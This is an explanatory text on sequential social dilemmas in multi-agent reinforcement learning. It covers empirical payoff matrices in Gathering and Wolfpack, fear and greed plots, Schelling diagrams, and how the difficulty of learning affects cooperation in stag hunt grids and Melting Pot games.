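Suppose that two peaceful agents collect 100 apples each (R = 100) and two aggressive agents collect 60 each (P = 60). When a peaceful agent meets an aggressive one, the peaceful agent collects 30 (S = 30) and the aggressive agent 130 (T = 130). Mutual cooperation yields more than either mutual defection or being exploited, and 2R = 200 exceeds T + S = 160. Greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are both 30, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If a rule change reduced T to 95 and left the other payoffs unchanged, greed would disappear and the same two kinds of agent would be playing a stag hunt.

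### Gathering

In Gathering, two players collect apples on a small map. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back a fixed number of steps after a player takes it. Players can also fire a beam in a straight line. A player hit twice is "tagged" and leaves the game for a fixed time. Tagging earns no reward directly, so a player's only reason to do it is to have the apples alone for a while.

Leibo and colleagues varied the apples' respawn time, which controls how plentiful apples are, and the length of the time-out, which controls how much a tagged player loses. They trained agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes, at each combination of settings. They measured aggression as the number of times an agent fired, divided by the time both players were in the game. If they had counted only shots, an agent that was good at tagging could have looked peaceful, because it would spend much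 of the episode with nobody to fire at.

Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or time-outs were long, and less aggressive where apples were plentiful or time-outs were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

A rough calculation shows why both settings matter. Suppose a player can collect at most 0.2 apples per step and collects none during the 10 steps it needs to tag its rival.

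| Apples growing per step | Each player's share | Extra apples per step while the rival is out | Apples lost while aiming | Time-out needed for tagging to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | more than 10 steps |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.5 | more than 30 steps |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | none is long enough |

In the last row, each player already collects apples as fast as it can, so it gains nothing by removing the other. Leibo and colleagues give the same explanation for the peaceful behaviour they found when apples were very abundant.

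To build the payoff matrices, the team used policies trained in worlds with plentiful apples and short time-outs as cooperators, and policies trained in worlds with scarce apples and long time-outs as defectors. It then played these policies against each other at every combination of apple supply and time-out length. Some combinations produced no dilemma, and most of the others produced a prisoner's dilemma.

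Greed arises because an aggressive agent can remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. Fear arises because a peaceful agent does worse against an aggressive rival than another aggressive agent would, so S is lower than P. Two aggressive agents also spend much of the episode tagged, but Leibo and colleagues explain that they typically take turns tagging each other, so each has some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never tags its rival, so it never gets that time.

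### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two players are wolves chasing a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance of it, called the capture radius, receives a reward. A wolf receives r_lone if it is the only one within the radius, and each wolf receives r_team if both are. The game's premise is that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one.

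Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius and the ratio of r_team to r_lone. They measured behaviour as two minus the average number of wolves per capture. Since every capture involves one or two wolves, this equals the share of captures made by a lone wolf. If three captures in four are joint, the average is 1.75 wolves and the measure is 0.25.

A larger team reward and a larger radius both led to more wolves per capture, which the researchers interpreted as more cooperation. The radius result is harder to interpret because a larger radius also counts a capture as joint when the second wolf just happens to be nearby, so the measure could rise even if the wolves moved exactly as before. The number of wolves per capture also describes a pair of agents, whereas the formal definition requires a measure of a single policy.

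The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. Sometimes they found each other first and then hunted together. Other times, one wolf found the prey and waited beside it for the other. If its partner hunts alone, a wolf that is still looking for the partner gets nothing when the catch happens far away, but a wolf waiting within the capture radius receives the team reward whichever wolf touches the prey.

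To build the matrices, Leibo and colleagues took cooperators from worlds with a large radius and a high team reward, and defectors from worlds where both were small. Across different settings, the matrices included chicken, stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. The wolves' incentives in Wolfpack therefore depend on the radius and the rewards, so the name alone doesn't identify a single matrix game.

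### Plotting fear against greed

Leibo and colleagues display all these matrices on one plot, with fear, P − S, on the horizontal axis and greed, T − R, on the vertical axis. Here both differences can be negative. Each matrix is a point, and its quadrant determines the type of game:

| Quadrant | P − S | T − R | Game | Canonical example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | negative | positive | Chicken | (−1, 1) |
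| Lower right | positive | negative | Stag hunt | (1, −1) |
| Upper right | positive | positive | Prisoner's dilemma | (1, 1) |
| Lower left | negative | negative | No dilemma | – |

The quadrants apply only to matrices that also meet the other three conditions. The team separately marked the points where mutual cooperation was no better than mutual defection.

A point's position within its quadrant also matters. In the stag hunt quadrant, cooperation is risk-dominant below the diagonal where fear and greed sum to zero, and defection is risk-dominant above it. The canonical stag hunt lies exactly on this line, and Garrido-Merchán's version, at (2, −1), lies above it. Points near an axis should be classified with caution, because a small error in the average returns could move them into a quadrant that represents a different game.

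The plot doesn't show how much the players gain from cooperating. A prisoner's dilemma with R = 10, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 11 lies at (1, 1), the same point as the canonical one. Mutual cooperation is worth 9 more than mutual defection in the first game and 2 more in the canonical game. The threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation at discount factors of 1/10 or higher in the first game, compared with 1/3 or higher in the canonical game.

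### Schelling diagrams for larger groups

With more than two players, the payoff matrix quickly becomes unwieldy. Five players who each choose between two policies produce 32 combinations, each with five payoffs. If the players are interchangeable, however, a player's payoff depends only on its own choice and on how many of the others cooperate. Ten payoffs are then enough, and they fit on a graph with two lines, called a Schelling diagram after the economist Thomas Schelling.

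Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, had already extended empirical game-theoretic analysis to many players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, then based the definition of an N-player sequential social dilemma on Schelling diagrams. Let C(x) be the payoff to a cooperator when x of the other players cooperate, and D(x) the payoff to a defector in the same situation. The game is a dilemma if:

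1. C(N − 1) > D(0), so everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0), so a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors.
3. D(x) > C(x) when x is small (fear), or when x is large (greed), or both.

This notation comes from Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, and avoids a problem in the earlier notation of Hughes and colleagues. They state the conditions using R_c(ℓ) and R_d(ℓ), the average payoffs of the cooperators and the defectors in a group that contains ℓ cooperators. Taken literally, this compares two different players instead of one player's two options. In the canonical stag hunt, a hare hunter beside a stag hunter earns 3 and the stag hunter earns 0. Under the literal reading, this counts as greed, although nobody can gain by abandoning a partner who hunts stag. However, Hughes and colleagues actually plot R_c(ℓ + 1)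 and R_d(ℓ), which correctly compare one player's two options.

The N-player definition is also looser than the two-player one, because it does not require 2R > T + S. A game with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 7 meets the N-player definition but not the two-player one, since two players earn more by taking turns to defect than by both cooperating every time.

With two players, x is either 0 or 1, so line C runs from S to R and line D runs from P to T. Fear is the gap D − C at x = 0, and greed is the same gap at x = 1.

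| Game | Cooperator's line | Defector's line | How the lines compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 1 to 3 | 0 to 4 | Defecting is worse at the left and better at the right |
| Stag hunt | 0 to 4 | 1 to 3 | Defecting is better at the left and worse at the right |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 to 3 | 1 to 4 | Defecting is better throughout |

The diagram also shows the pure equilibria. A group with k cooperators is in equilibrium if no cooperator gains by defecting (C(k − 1) ≥ D(k − 1)) and no defector gains by cooperating (D(k) ≥ C(k)). Only the second condition applies at k = 0, and only the first at k = N. Suppose there are five players and the lines cross between x = 1 and x = 2. In chicken, the group is in equilibrium with two cooperators and three defectors. In the stag hunt, it is in equilibrium when all five cooperate or all five defect, and a player does better by cooperating once at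 least two others do.

Du and colleagues measure how much coordination a dilemma requires by its minimum viable coalition size, the smallest number of cooperators at which each earns more than they would if everyone defected. In the canonical matrices, this number is 1 in chicken and 2 in stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma.

### What the diagrams show in Harvest and Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues applied the method to two grid worlds with five players each. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch with none left never recovers within the episode. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. The team modified both games to force agents to act as cooperators or defectors. Cooperators in Harvest couldn't pick apples where few remained, and defectors in Cleanup couldn't clean. To encourage cleaning, the team gave the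 agents who could still clean a small reward for the group's success. Both diagrams met the conditions for a social dilemma.

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) produced diagrams for nine grid worlds. They trained cooperators on a reward shared by the whole group and defectors on individual rewards. *OpenSocialJax* used language models instead of reinforcement learners, with five copies of OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna playing extended versions of Harvest and Cleanup. A line in each copy's instructions told it either to put the group's total first or to care only about its own score.

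| Study | What made agents cooperate | What made agents defect | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Limits on picking; a small group reward in Cleanup | The ordinary game; no ability to clean in Cleanup | Dilemma | Dilemma |
| Guo and colleagues (2025) | Shared reward during training | Individual reward during training | Fear | Greed |
| Guo and colleagues (2026) | Instruction to value the group | Instruction to value only oneself | Fear and greed | Greed |

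In both later studies, a defector in Cleanup earns more than a cooperator when enough others cooperate, because the defector can eat while they clean. The payoffs with language models matched chicken, because a lone cooperator still earned more than a player in a group of defectors, where nobody cleaned and no apples grew. In the 2025 version, the minimum viable coalition had at least three members, because apples didn't grow with fewer than three cooperators.

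In Harvest, a trained agent did better by cooperating when everyone else cooperated, as in a stag hunt, but a language model did better by defecting whatever the others did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. It isn't clear why, because both the policies and the world changed. The extended Harvest has coloured apples that ripen and rot under hidden rules. Each point on the language models' diagram also comes from only three sampled worlds.

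The layout of the map also affects how much damage a defector can do. In an open version of Harvest, the 2025 study found that a single defector severely reduced everyone else's returns by taking the last apples in each patch. In a version with the apples divided between two rooms, it took more than one defector to do this. A defector who had emptied one room had to find the entrance to the other before doing further damage.

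### How far to trust the matrix

A matrix or diagram describes only the policies that the researcher sampled. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues took their cooperators from environments where resources were plentiful and agents rarely fired, so these agents had little chance to learn to avoid beams. When they met aggressive agents in an environment where resources were scarce, their low returns may have reflected this lack of practice as well as their peacefulness. An agent that never fired but dodged well might have a higher S, and so less incentive to defect out of fear.

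The stage of training at which a researcher samples policies can matter as much as the game they were trained in. Perolat and colleagues trained a group of agents in a game much like Harvest, where a tagged player sat out for 25 steps. At first the agents moved at random and left plenty of apples. They then learned to harvest so efficiently that they stripped the map, and their returns bottomed out around episode 1,500, when they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. They later learned to tag one another more often, which left fewer agents harvesting at once, and returns recovered to slightly above their original level. Policies sampled at these three stages would therefore give different payoffs under the same rules.

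Averaging over varied policies can produce a matrix that describes none of them. Suppose half the sampled pairs of wolves play the canonical chicken and the other half play the canonical stag hunt. The averages are R = 3.5, S = 0.5, T = 3.5 and P = 0.5. Greed and fear are then both zero, so the averaged matrix does not count as a social dilemma, although every pair was in one. To detect this, a researcher also needs to check how returns vary from pair to pair.

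The thresholds also discard intermediate policies. These may be the most common outcome of training, so a matrix built from the extremes can describe a choice that few trained agents face. The formal definition sorts each policy by its own score, but in practice Leibo and colleagues sorted policies by the conditions in which the agents had trained. This is convenient, but agents trained in the same world can behave differently.

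A single score also misrepresents agents whose behaviour depends on their partner. An agent that fires only when fired upon looks cooperative with a peaceful partner and aggressive with a hostile one. A score based on beam use does not distinguish its self-defence from an unprovoked attack.

The length of play also affects whether a game counts as a social dilemma. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal if defecting is the best choice over any sufficiently short period, as it is in Harvest and Cleanup. Their simplified diagram for such a period has two flat lines, with the defector's above the cooperator's. Each player would then earn more if all five defected than if all five cooperated, so the first condition fails and there is no dilemma. In Harvest, individual and group interests conflict only once the episode is long enough for empty patches to reduce the harvest.

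Even a matrix averaged over long episodes treats each policy as a single choice made before play begins, which hides how the players react to each other during the episode. In Gathering, P results from two agents repeatedly tagging each other, but the matrix records only their average return. The matrix also omits policies that respond to what the partner does. One such policy, which could be added to the canonical prisoner's dilemma, is a retaliator that stays peaceful until the other player attacks and then fights back. Suppose two retaliators earn 3 each, as do a retaliator and a cooperator, while a retaliator facing a defector earns 0.9 and the defector earns 1.1. A player facing a retaliator then gets 3 by staying peaceful and 1.1 by defecting, so two retaliators are in equilibrium. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the original matrix because that matrix leaves out the retaliator.

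The procedure also may not recover a matrix that the designers built into the world. One of the nine worlds in *SocialJax* is an arena that rewards each encounter between two agents according to a prisoner's dilemma, which has both greed and fear. But Guo and colleagues found that the Schelling diagram for whole policies showed mainly greed. Agents in the arena have to collect resources and meet partners before they receive any reward, so a policy's return depends on more than the payoffs of a single encounter.

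The matrix also doesn't show how hard each policy was to learn. Gathering and Wolfpack can both yield a prisoner's dilemma, but when Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents defected more often in Gathering and less often in Wolfpack.

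## When cooperating or defecting is hard to learn

An untrained agent must learn how to tag a rival or hunt with a partner while also learning whether doing so is worthwhile, whereas the player in an empirical payoff matrix chooses from ready-made policies. The agent can judge each option only by the results of its own unskilled attempts, so it may abandon a strategy that would have been worthwhile after more practice.

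The earlier figures for Gathering illustrate this. Suppose apples grow at 0.2 per step, two peaceful players collect 0.1 each, and a tagged player sits out for 25 steps. A practised agent that needs 10 steps to tag its rival loses 1 apple while aiming and gains 2.5 while the rival is away. A beginner that needs 40 steps loses 4 apples for the same gain, so its experience discourages tagging, even though a matrix measured with practised agents would show greed.

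### Changing the agents instead of the world

In their third experiment, Leibo and colleagues kept Gathering and Wolfpack the same but varied the agents' neural network size, discount factor and the number of recent steps each agent stored and learned from. As before, they measured defection by beam use in Gathering and by lone captures in Wolfpack.

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
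|---|---|---|
| Larger network | rises | falls |
| Higher discount factor (more patience) | rises | rises |
| Larger store of experience | falls | falls |

The researchers attribute the effect of network size to differences in how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an aggressive agent has to aim at a moving opponent, while a peaceful one can collect apples while mostly ignoring the other player. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore its partner, but wolves that hunt together have to adjust to each other's positions. A larger network makes it easier to learn the more complex behaviour, which is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

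Gathering and Wolfpack are only loosely comparable. Both can yield a prisoner's dilemma, which on its own would suggest that the same change should have the same effect in both. But Leibo and colleagues did not match a Gathering world and a Wolfpack world with the same four payoffs, and they report no separate measure of how well the agents aimed or coordinated. Their explanation is still an inference, though it fits the opposite effects well.

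The larger store held a million steps, or 1,000 episodes, instead of 100,000 steps. Leibo and colleagues suggest that it gave agents more experience of the other player's behaviour. They argue that this improves an agent's dodging more than its aim in Gathering, and gives the wolves in Wolfpack more opportunity to learn to hunt together. Another possible explanation is that an agent learning from 1,000 past episodes reacts more slowly to its partner's latest changes. Slow learning favoured cooperation in Ding and colleagues' study of Q-learners with one round of memory. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

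In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) started Q-learners at mutual defection in a one-shot stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, and the learners reached cooperation sooner with smaller batches. This seems to point the other way, but Leibo and colleagues varied the pool of past steps from which the network learns, whereas a batch here is the set of B interactions that a learner averages in a single update. Averaging over few interactions leaves random error in the estimates, in proportion to 1/√B, and this error can move a pair of learners away from mutual defection.

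### Why patience can lead to more conflict

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience supports cooperation because the punishment for defecting comes later than the gain. Geng and colleagues derive similar conditions for Q-learners. In their donation game, a player can give up c so that its partner gains b, so R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. If the players remember the last round, win-stay, lose-shift is a stable outcome of learning when the discount factor γ is greater than c/(b − c), which is 1/4 for b = 5 and c = 1. In simulations with γ = 0.999, agents that began as defectors learned this rule.

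Agents do not need memory to cooperate if the current state of the world shows the effects of past behaviour. Geng and colleagues also study a donation game with two states. Cooperation gives the partner a benefit of b_A in the productive state and a smaller benefit of b_B in the degraded state. Any defection leads to the degraded state, and mutual cooperation maintains or restores the productive one. Agents that see only the current state can sustain cooperation in both states if γ > c/(b_A − b_B). With b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and a cooperation cost of c = 1, the threshold is 1/3.

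Gathering reverses the order of gains and losses. An aggressive agent loses apples while it aims and gains them only after its rival has left, and Leibo and colleagues give this delay as the likely reason why patient agents fight more. The earlier example can be extended to include discounting. If aiming takes 10 steps, costs 0.1 apples per step and then brings in an extra 0.1 per step during a time-out of N steps, tagging pays when

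γ¹⁰(2 − γᴺ) > 1.

At γ = 0.99, a time-out of 12 steps is long enough to make tagging worthwhile. At γ = 0.95 the time-out has to last 22 steps, and at γ = 0.9 tagging is never worthwhile. When apples were very abundant, even the patient agents in the 2017 experiment did not learn to defect.

Gathering also lacks most of the feedback that makes patient agents more likely to cooperate in the games of Geng and colleagues. Its agents have no memory, so they cannot punish an earlier attack, and aggression does no lasting damage to the supply of apples. The two sets of results are compatible because a higher discount factor gives more weight to delayed consequences, and in Gathering the main delayed consequence is the reward for tagging.

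This doesn't account for Wolfpack, where patience also increased defection. A wolf that waits for its partner gives up an immediate capture for a larger reward later, so we would expect patience to favour hunting together. Leibo and colleagues don't explain this result.

A high discount factor can also make cooperation stable without making it easy to learn. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) studies learners in a prisoner's dilemma with two states. The learners reached a high-reward solution from one starting point whenever the discount factor was above a critical value, but when they started from uniformly random behaviour, none came close to that solution at any discount factor tested.

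### A stag hunt on a 5 × 5 grid

*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* provides the most detailed test of how a world's rules affect learning. Yasir, Howes and colleagues put two agents, a stag and two plants on a 5 × 5 grid. Both agents see the whole grid and, at each step, move one cell or stay put. If they occupy the stag's cell together, each earns 25. An agent alone on that cell loses 1, and an agent on a plant earns 2 whatever the other does. An agent stays where it is after its first reward or loss, and the episode ends once both agents have received a reward or loss. The rewards correspond to a matrix with R = 25, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 2.

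The team created eight variants by fixing or randomising the agents' starting cells, the stag's starting cell and the stag's movement. When the stag did not move at random, it headed for the nearest agent. The team trained the agents five times in each variant, for 4 million steps each time. The agents learned independently using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes successful actions more likely while limiting how much the policy changes at each update.

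| Starting cells | Stag heads for the nearest agent | Stag moves at random |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed | mostly hunting | mutual foraging |
| Agents random, stag fixed | mostly hunting | mutual foraging |
| Agents fixed, stag random | mostly hunting | mostly hunting |
| All random | mostly hunting | mutual foraging |

In the variants where agents mostly hunted, the pair's average total approached 50 but didn't settle there, so some foraging remained. In the other three variants, the average total rarely exceeded 4, the total for two foragers.

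Yasir and colleagues attribute these failures to complexity, meaning how much of the world is random, but the number of random features alone doesn't explain the results in the table. When only the stag's movement was random, agents foraged, but when its starting cell was also random, they mostly hunted. The stag moved randomly in all three failures, but agents did not fail every time it did.

The team trained new pairs in two stages to find out whether agents could do better in the three failing variants. For the first 500 rounds, foraging earned nothing and agents lost 0.5 at every step, so they could gain only by hunting together. For the next 500 rounds, the team restored the original rewards. The agents still hunted part of the time, and their totals rose well above 4.

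The team then had hunters from the two-stage training and foragers from the original training play each other for 5,000 episodes in each variant. The table below shows the average of the two players' results and the threshold (P − S)/[(R − T) + (P − S)]. Hunting is the better choice when the probability that the partner hunts is above this threshold.

| Payoffs | R | S | T | P | R − T | P − S | Hunting is better above |
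|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards as designed | 25 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 23 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Only the stag's movement random | 15.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 13.3 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| Stag's movement and agents' starts random | 10.8 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Everything random | 8.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.19 |

All three measured matrices are stag hunts, and they also show that hunting was hard to carry out. An agent receives 25, 2 or −1 in each episode, so R implies that two trained hunters caught the stag together in about 60% of episodes in the first variant, 40% in the second and a third in the last.

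Yasir and colleagues conclude that worlds with the same matrix can lead to very different behaviour. All eight variants share the same designed rewards, but the team measured matrices only for the three failing variants, so we don't know whether the five successful ones would have produced similar payoffs.

### Which choice is risk-dominant?

By the standard test, hunting is the risk-dominant equilibrium under the designed rewards, because R − T (23) is greater than P − S (3). Against a partner who hunts half the time, hunting earns 12 on average and foraging earns 2. Hunting also passes the test in all three measured matrices. Yasir and colleagues, however, describe foraging as the risk-dominant equilibrium.

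Foraging has the better worst case and is an equilibrium, but neither property makes it risk-dominant. It guarantees 2, while a hunter may lose 1. It is an equilibrium because a hunter who meets a forager earns about 0.4 instead of the 1.9 or 2.0 it could get by foraging.

The distinction matters because some theories predict that noisy learners will end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the stag hunt of Geng and colleagues, cooperation is risk-dominant because R + S = 4 exceeds T + P = 3. With rare exploration and learning rate α, the rate at which learners leave defection falls with batch size B roughly as exp(−B/16α). The rate at which they leave cooperation falls much faster, roughly as exp(−4B/α), so the pair spends more of its time cooperating.

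The learning rule can override this tendency. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two rules in a two-stage stag hunt where hare is risk-dominant. Log-linear learning, in which players usually choose the better reply but sometimes make mistakes, settled on hare. Theory predicts that the other rule, designed to favour outcomes that are better for everyone, will select stag. Changing a single setting, the agents' risk aversion, can have a similar effect. In the 9 × 9 stag hunt of *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, the least risk-averse teams earned about 60 and the most risk-averse about 20 with the same payoffs.

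Yasir and colleagues trained agents with no built-in preference for safe rewards, and hunting was risk-dominant. If risk dominance had determined the outcome, the agents would have hunted.

### Incentives or exploration?

The threshold of 0.12 is the chance that the partner has chosen a hunting policy. Early in training neither agent has such a policy, so what matters is whether both happen to be on the stag's cell at the same moment. As a rough estimate, a partner wandering at random over 25 cells is on any particular one about 4% of the time. An agent that steps onto the stag then earns

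0.04 × 25 − 0.96 × 1 = 0.04

on average, compared with 2 on a plant. It learns to avoid the stag, which makes a joint capture even less likely, and the pair may never find out that hunting together is worth 25.

Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralisation. An agent judges an action by averaging over everything its partner currently does, so an action that needs a well-matched reply looks worse than a mediocre one that works with any reply. It can happen even when the players' interests are identical. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two agents always receive the same payoff:

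| | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 0 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Agent plays 1 | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent plays 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Against a partner who picks at random, the three actions earn −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33 on average. Independent learners that start from these estimates settle on action 2 and earn 4, even though no conflict of interest prevents them from earning 10. A central controller that tried the joint actions would find the payoff of 10 immediately.

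On the grid, Yasir and colleagues also trained a single PPO policy that saw both agents' observations, chose both agents' moves and maximised their combined reward. It failed in the same three variants as the independent learners, even though it was choosing between a total reward of 50 and a total of 4. Greed and fear cannot explain this failure, because a single controller has no private interest and no partner to distrust. Mutual foraging can therefore arise in these worlds without conflicting incentives.

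The two-stage training supports the same conclusion. Once agents had learned to hunt, they kept hunting under the original rewards, although they could have gone back to foraging. The incentives were therefore enough to sustain some hunting, and the difficulty was discovering it. Incentives still help explain why foraging persists, since neither forager gains by switching to hunting alone.

Yasir and colleagues considered and rejected insufficient exploration as an explanation. In their main experiments, they set the entropy coefficient, which rewards a PPO agent for varying its choices, to zero. They then searched for better settings, including coefficients between 0.05 and 0.3, and trained with the best ones for 48 million steps. The agents still foraged. This makes it less likely that they simply needed more random moves or training time, but the search covered only five trials per variant.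 An entropy bonus also makes each agent's moves more varied without making the two agents more likely to reach the stag together.

The controller's failure is also limited evidence, because it may have failed partly for reasons that don't apply to the independent learners. It had to choose among 25 combinations of moves instead of five single moves, and in the easier variants its results varied more between runs than theirs did. A more direct test would keep the original rewards but start some episodes with both agents next to the stag. If the agents then learned to hunt and continued once no episodes started this way, exploration would be the main obstacle.

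### Separating the two causes

One way to isolate exploration is to study tasks in which all the agents have the same goal. In *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019), eight agents hunt eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid and incur a penalty for failed captures. Independent Q-learners earned a return of zero, and so did two well-known methods that train agents together on a shared reward. The paper attributes this to relative overgeneralisation. Agents that have learned to avoid the catch action stop gathering the experience they need to learn its value.

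*Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) varies the penalty for trying to catch prey alone, which plays the same role as the low S in a stag hunt. Without a penalty, a fully centralised method and a fully decentralised one performed about equally well. As the penalty grew, the decentralised agents learned more slowly and ended with a worse result. Only the paper's own method, which lets agents learn whom to attend to, reached the best outcome quickly and reliably. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) also notes that independent learners end up at the safe equilibrium when the payoff for hunting the stag alone is low enough.

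Randomness in the environment adds to the problem by making failures harder to interpret. In *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), two firefighters on a grid have to coordinate to put out a fire while randomly moving civilians block their way. Learners that ignore some bad results can be misled by lucky ones, while learners that average all results suffer from relative overgeneralisation. In one layout, the firefighters could see each other at the decisive moments, and independent learners mostly found the better joint policies. Similarly, when the stag moves randomly, an agent that ends up alone on the stag's cell can't easily tell whether its partner failed to cooperate or the stag moved unexpectedly.

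Two proposed remedies change how agents learn without changing the game's payoffs. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has each agent assume that the others will choose actions leading to the equilibrium that is best for everyone. This assumption is reasonable in a stag hunt, where all players prefer the same outcome, but would be a poor one in a prisoner's dilemma. *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives agents a bonus for exploring new situations as a team, because two agents exploring separately rarely try the right combination.

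A fully shared reward removes the conflict of interest and leaves only the difficulty of learning. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues trained agents in Cleanup and varied how much each agent valued the others' rewards. Agents that valued only their own apples earned nothing. The average return was 970 when agents valued everyone's apples equally, and 1,780 when they valued another agent's apple half as much as their own. If conflicting incentives had been the only obstacle, equal weights should have done at least as well. Guo and colleagues suggest that a fully shared reward makes it hard for agents to tell which of their own actions helped. In the open version of Harvest, however, the fully shared reward gave the best result.

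Exploration can help agents learn that cooperating pays in a stag hunt, but it can undermine cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by letting them discover that defecting pays. Geng and colleagues show that memoryless Q-learners with high enough starting estimates can keep cooperating in a one-shot donation game if their exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), or about 29% when b = 2 and c = 1. Above that rate, only mutual defection is stable. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied exploration and the harshness of the payoffs separately, with 30 runs for each combination. Cooperation declined as either increased. With little exploration, it remained high even when the payoffs favoured defection, but with more exploration it fell rapidly as the payoffs became harsher.

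In some games, exploring is the cooperative act. In *PIMAEX* (2025), each agent can either consume or explore. Exploring brings no immediate reward and may carry a penalty, but it eventually increases production for everyone. An attempt is guaranteed to succeed only if at least two agents explore at the same time. An agent that doesn't explore may have failed to learn the benefit, or it may be leaving the exploring to others.

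## Matrix games played by collecting resources

Gathering and Wolfpack differ both in their payoffs and in how much skill each choice takes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the payoffs. Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite for testing groups of learning agents, includes a family of grid worlds that keeps the required skill nearly constant and changes only the payoff matrix. In each of these games, such as "Chicken in the matrix", players collect coloured resources by walking over them. Green stands for cooperating and red for defecting, so an agent that can do one can also do the other.

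In Melting Pot, a "substrate" is a grid world without its agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite with eight-player substrates for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes an eight-player "Arena" version and a two-player "Repeated" version of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt. The agents start without knowing the rules or the payoff matrix and have to discover both by playing.

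### How an inventory becomes a reward

A round has five steps:

1. Each player starts with one green and one red resource in its inventory and adds more by walking over them.
2. Either player can fire an interaction beam. If the beam hits another player, the two have an encounter.
3. The game converts each inventory into a mixed strategy. A player with g green and r red resources cooperates with weight g/(g + r) and defects with weight r/(g + r).
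4. Each player receives the average payoff of two players who randomise with these weights. If A is the payoff matrix, v the weights of the player who fired and w those of the player who was hit, the rewards are vᵀAw and vᵀAᵀw.
5. Both players leave the map for a short time and return with one resource of each colour.

In Melting Pot's version of chicken, the matrix is [[3, 2], [5, 0]]. The rows are a player's own choice, green then red, and the columns are the partner's choice in the same order. Suppose one player picks up three green resources, giving it weights of (0.8, 0.2), and the other picks up three red ones, giving it (0.2, 0.8). The mostly green player receives

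0.8 × 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0 = 1.96

and the mostly red player receives

0.2 × 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0 = 3.76.

With pure strategies they would receive 2 and 5. Players receive the average itself, not the payoff from one of the four outcomes drawn at random, so a mixed inventory is a compromise between two choices and adds no risk.

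### The three matrices

Agapiou and colleagues give these payoffs, where p is the partner's share of green:

| Game | R | S | T | P | T − R | P − S | Advantage of red over green | Indifferent at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 | p = 1/2 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 − 4p | p = 1/2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + p | never |

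Greed and fear have the same signs as in the canonical matrices. Choosing red changes a player's payoff by equal and opposite amounts in chicken and the stag hunt. The stag hunt has the same payoffs as the 9 × 9 version described earlier, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

The indifference point of 1/2 affects how learning starts. Agents that wander at random pick up both colours, so if the colours are equally common, the average partner is about half green. Against such a partner, red earns 1.5 more than green in the prisoner's dilemma, but the two colours earn the same in chicken and the stag hunt. An untrained agent therefore has an immediate incentive to defect only in the prisoner's dilemma. In the other two games, the colour it learns to favour depends on whether its partners start to collect more green or more red.

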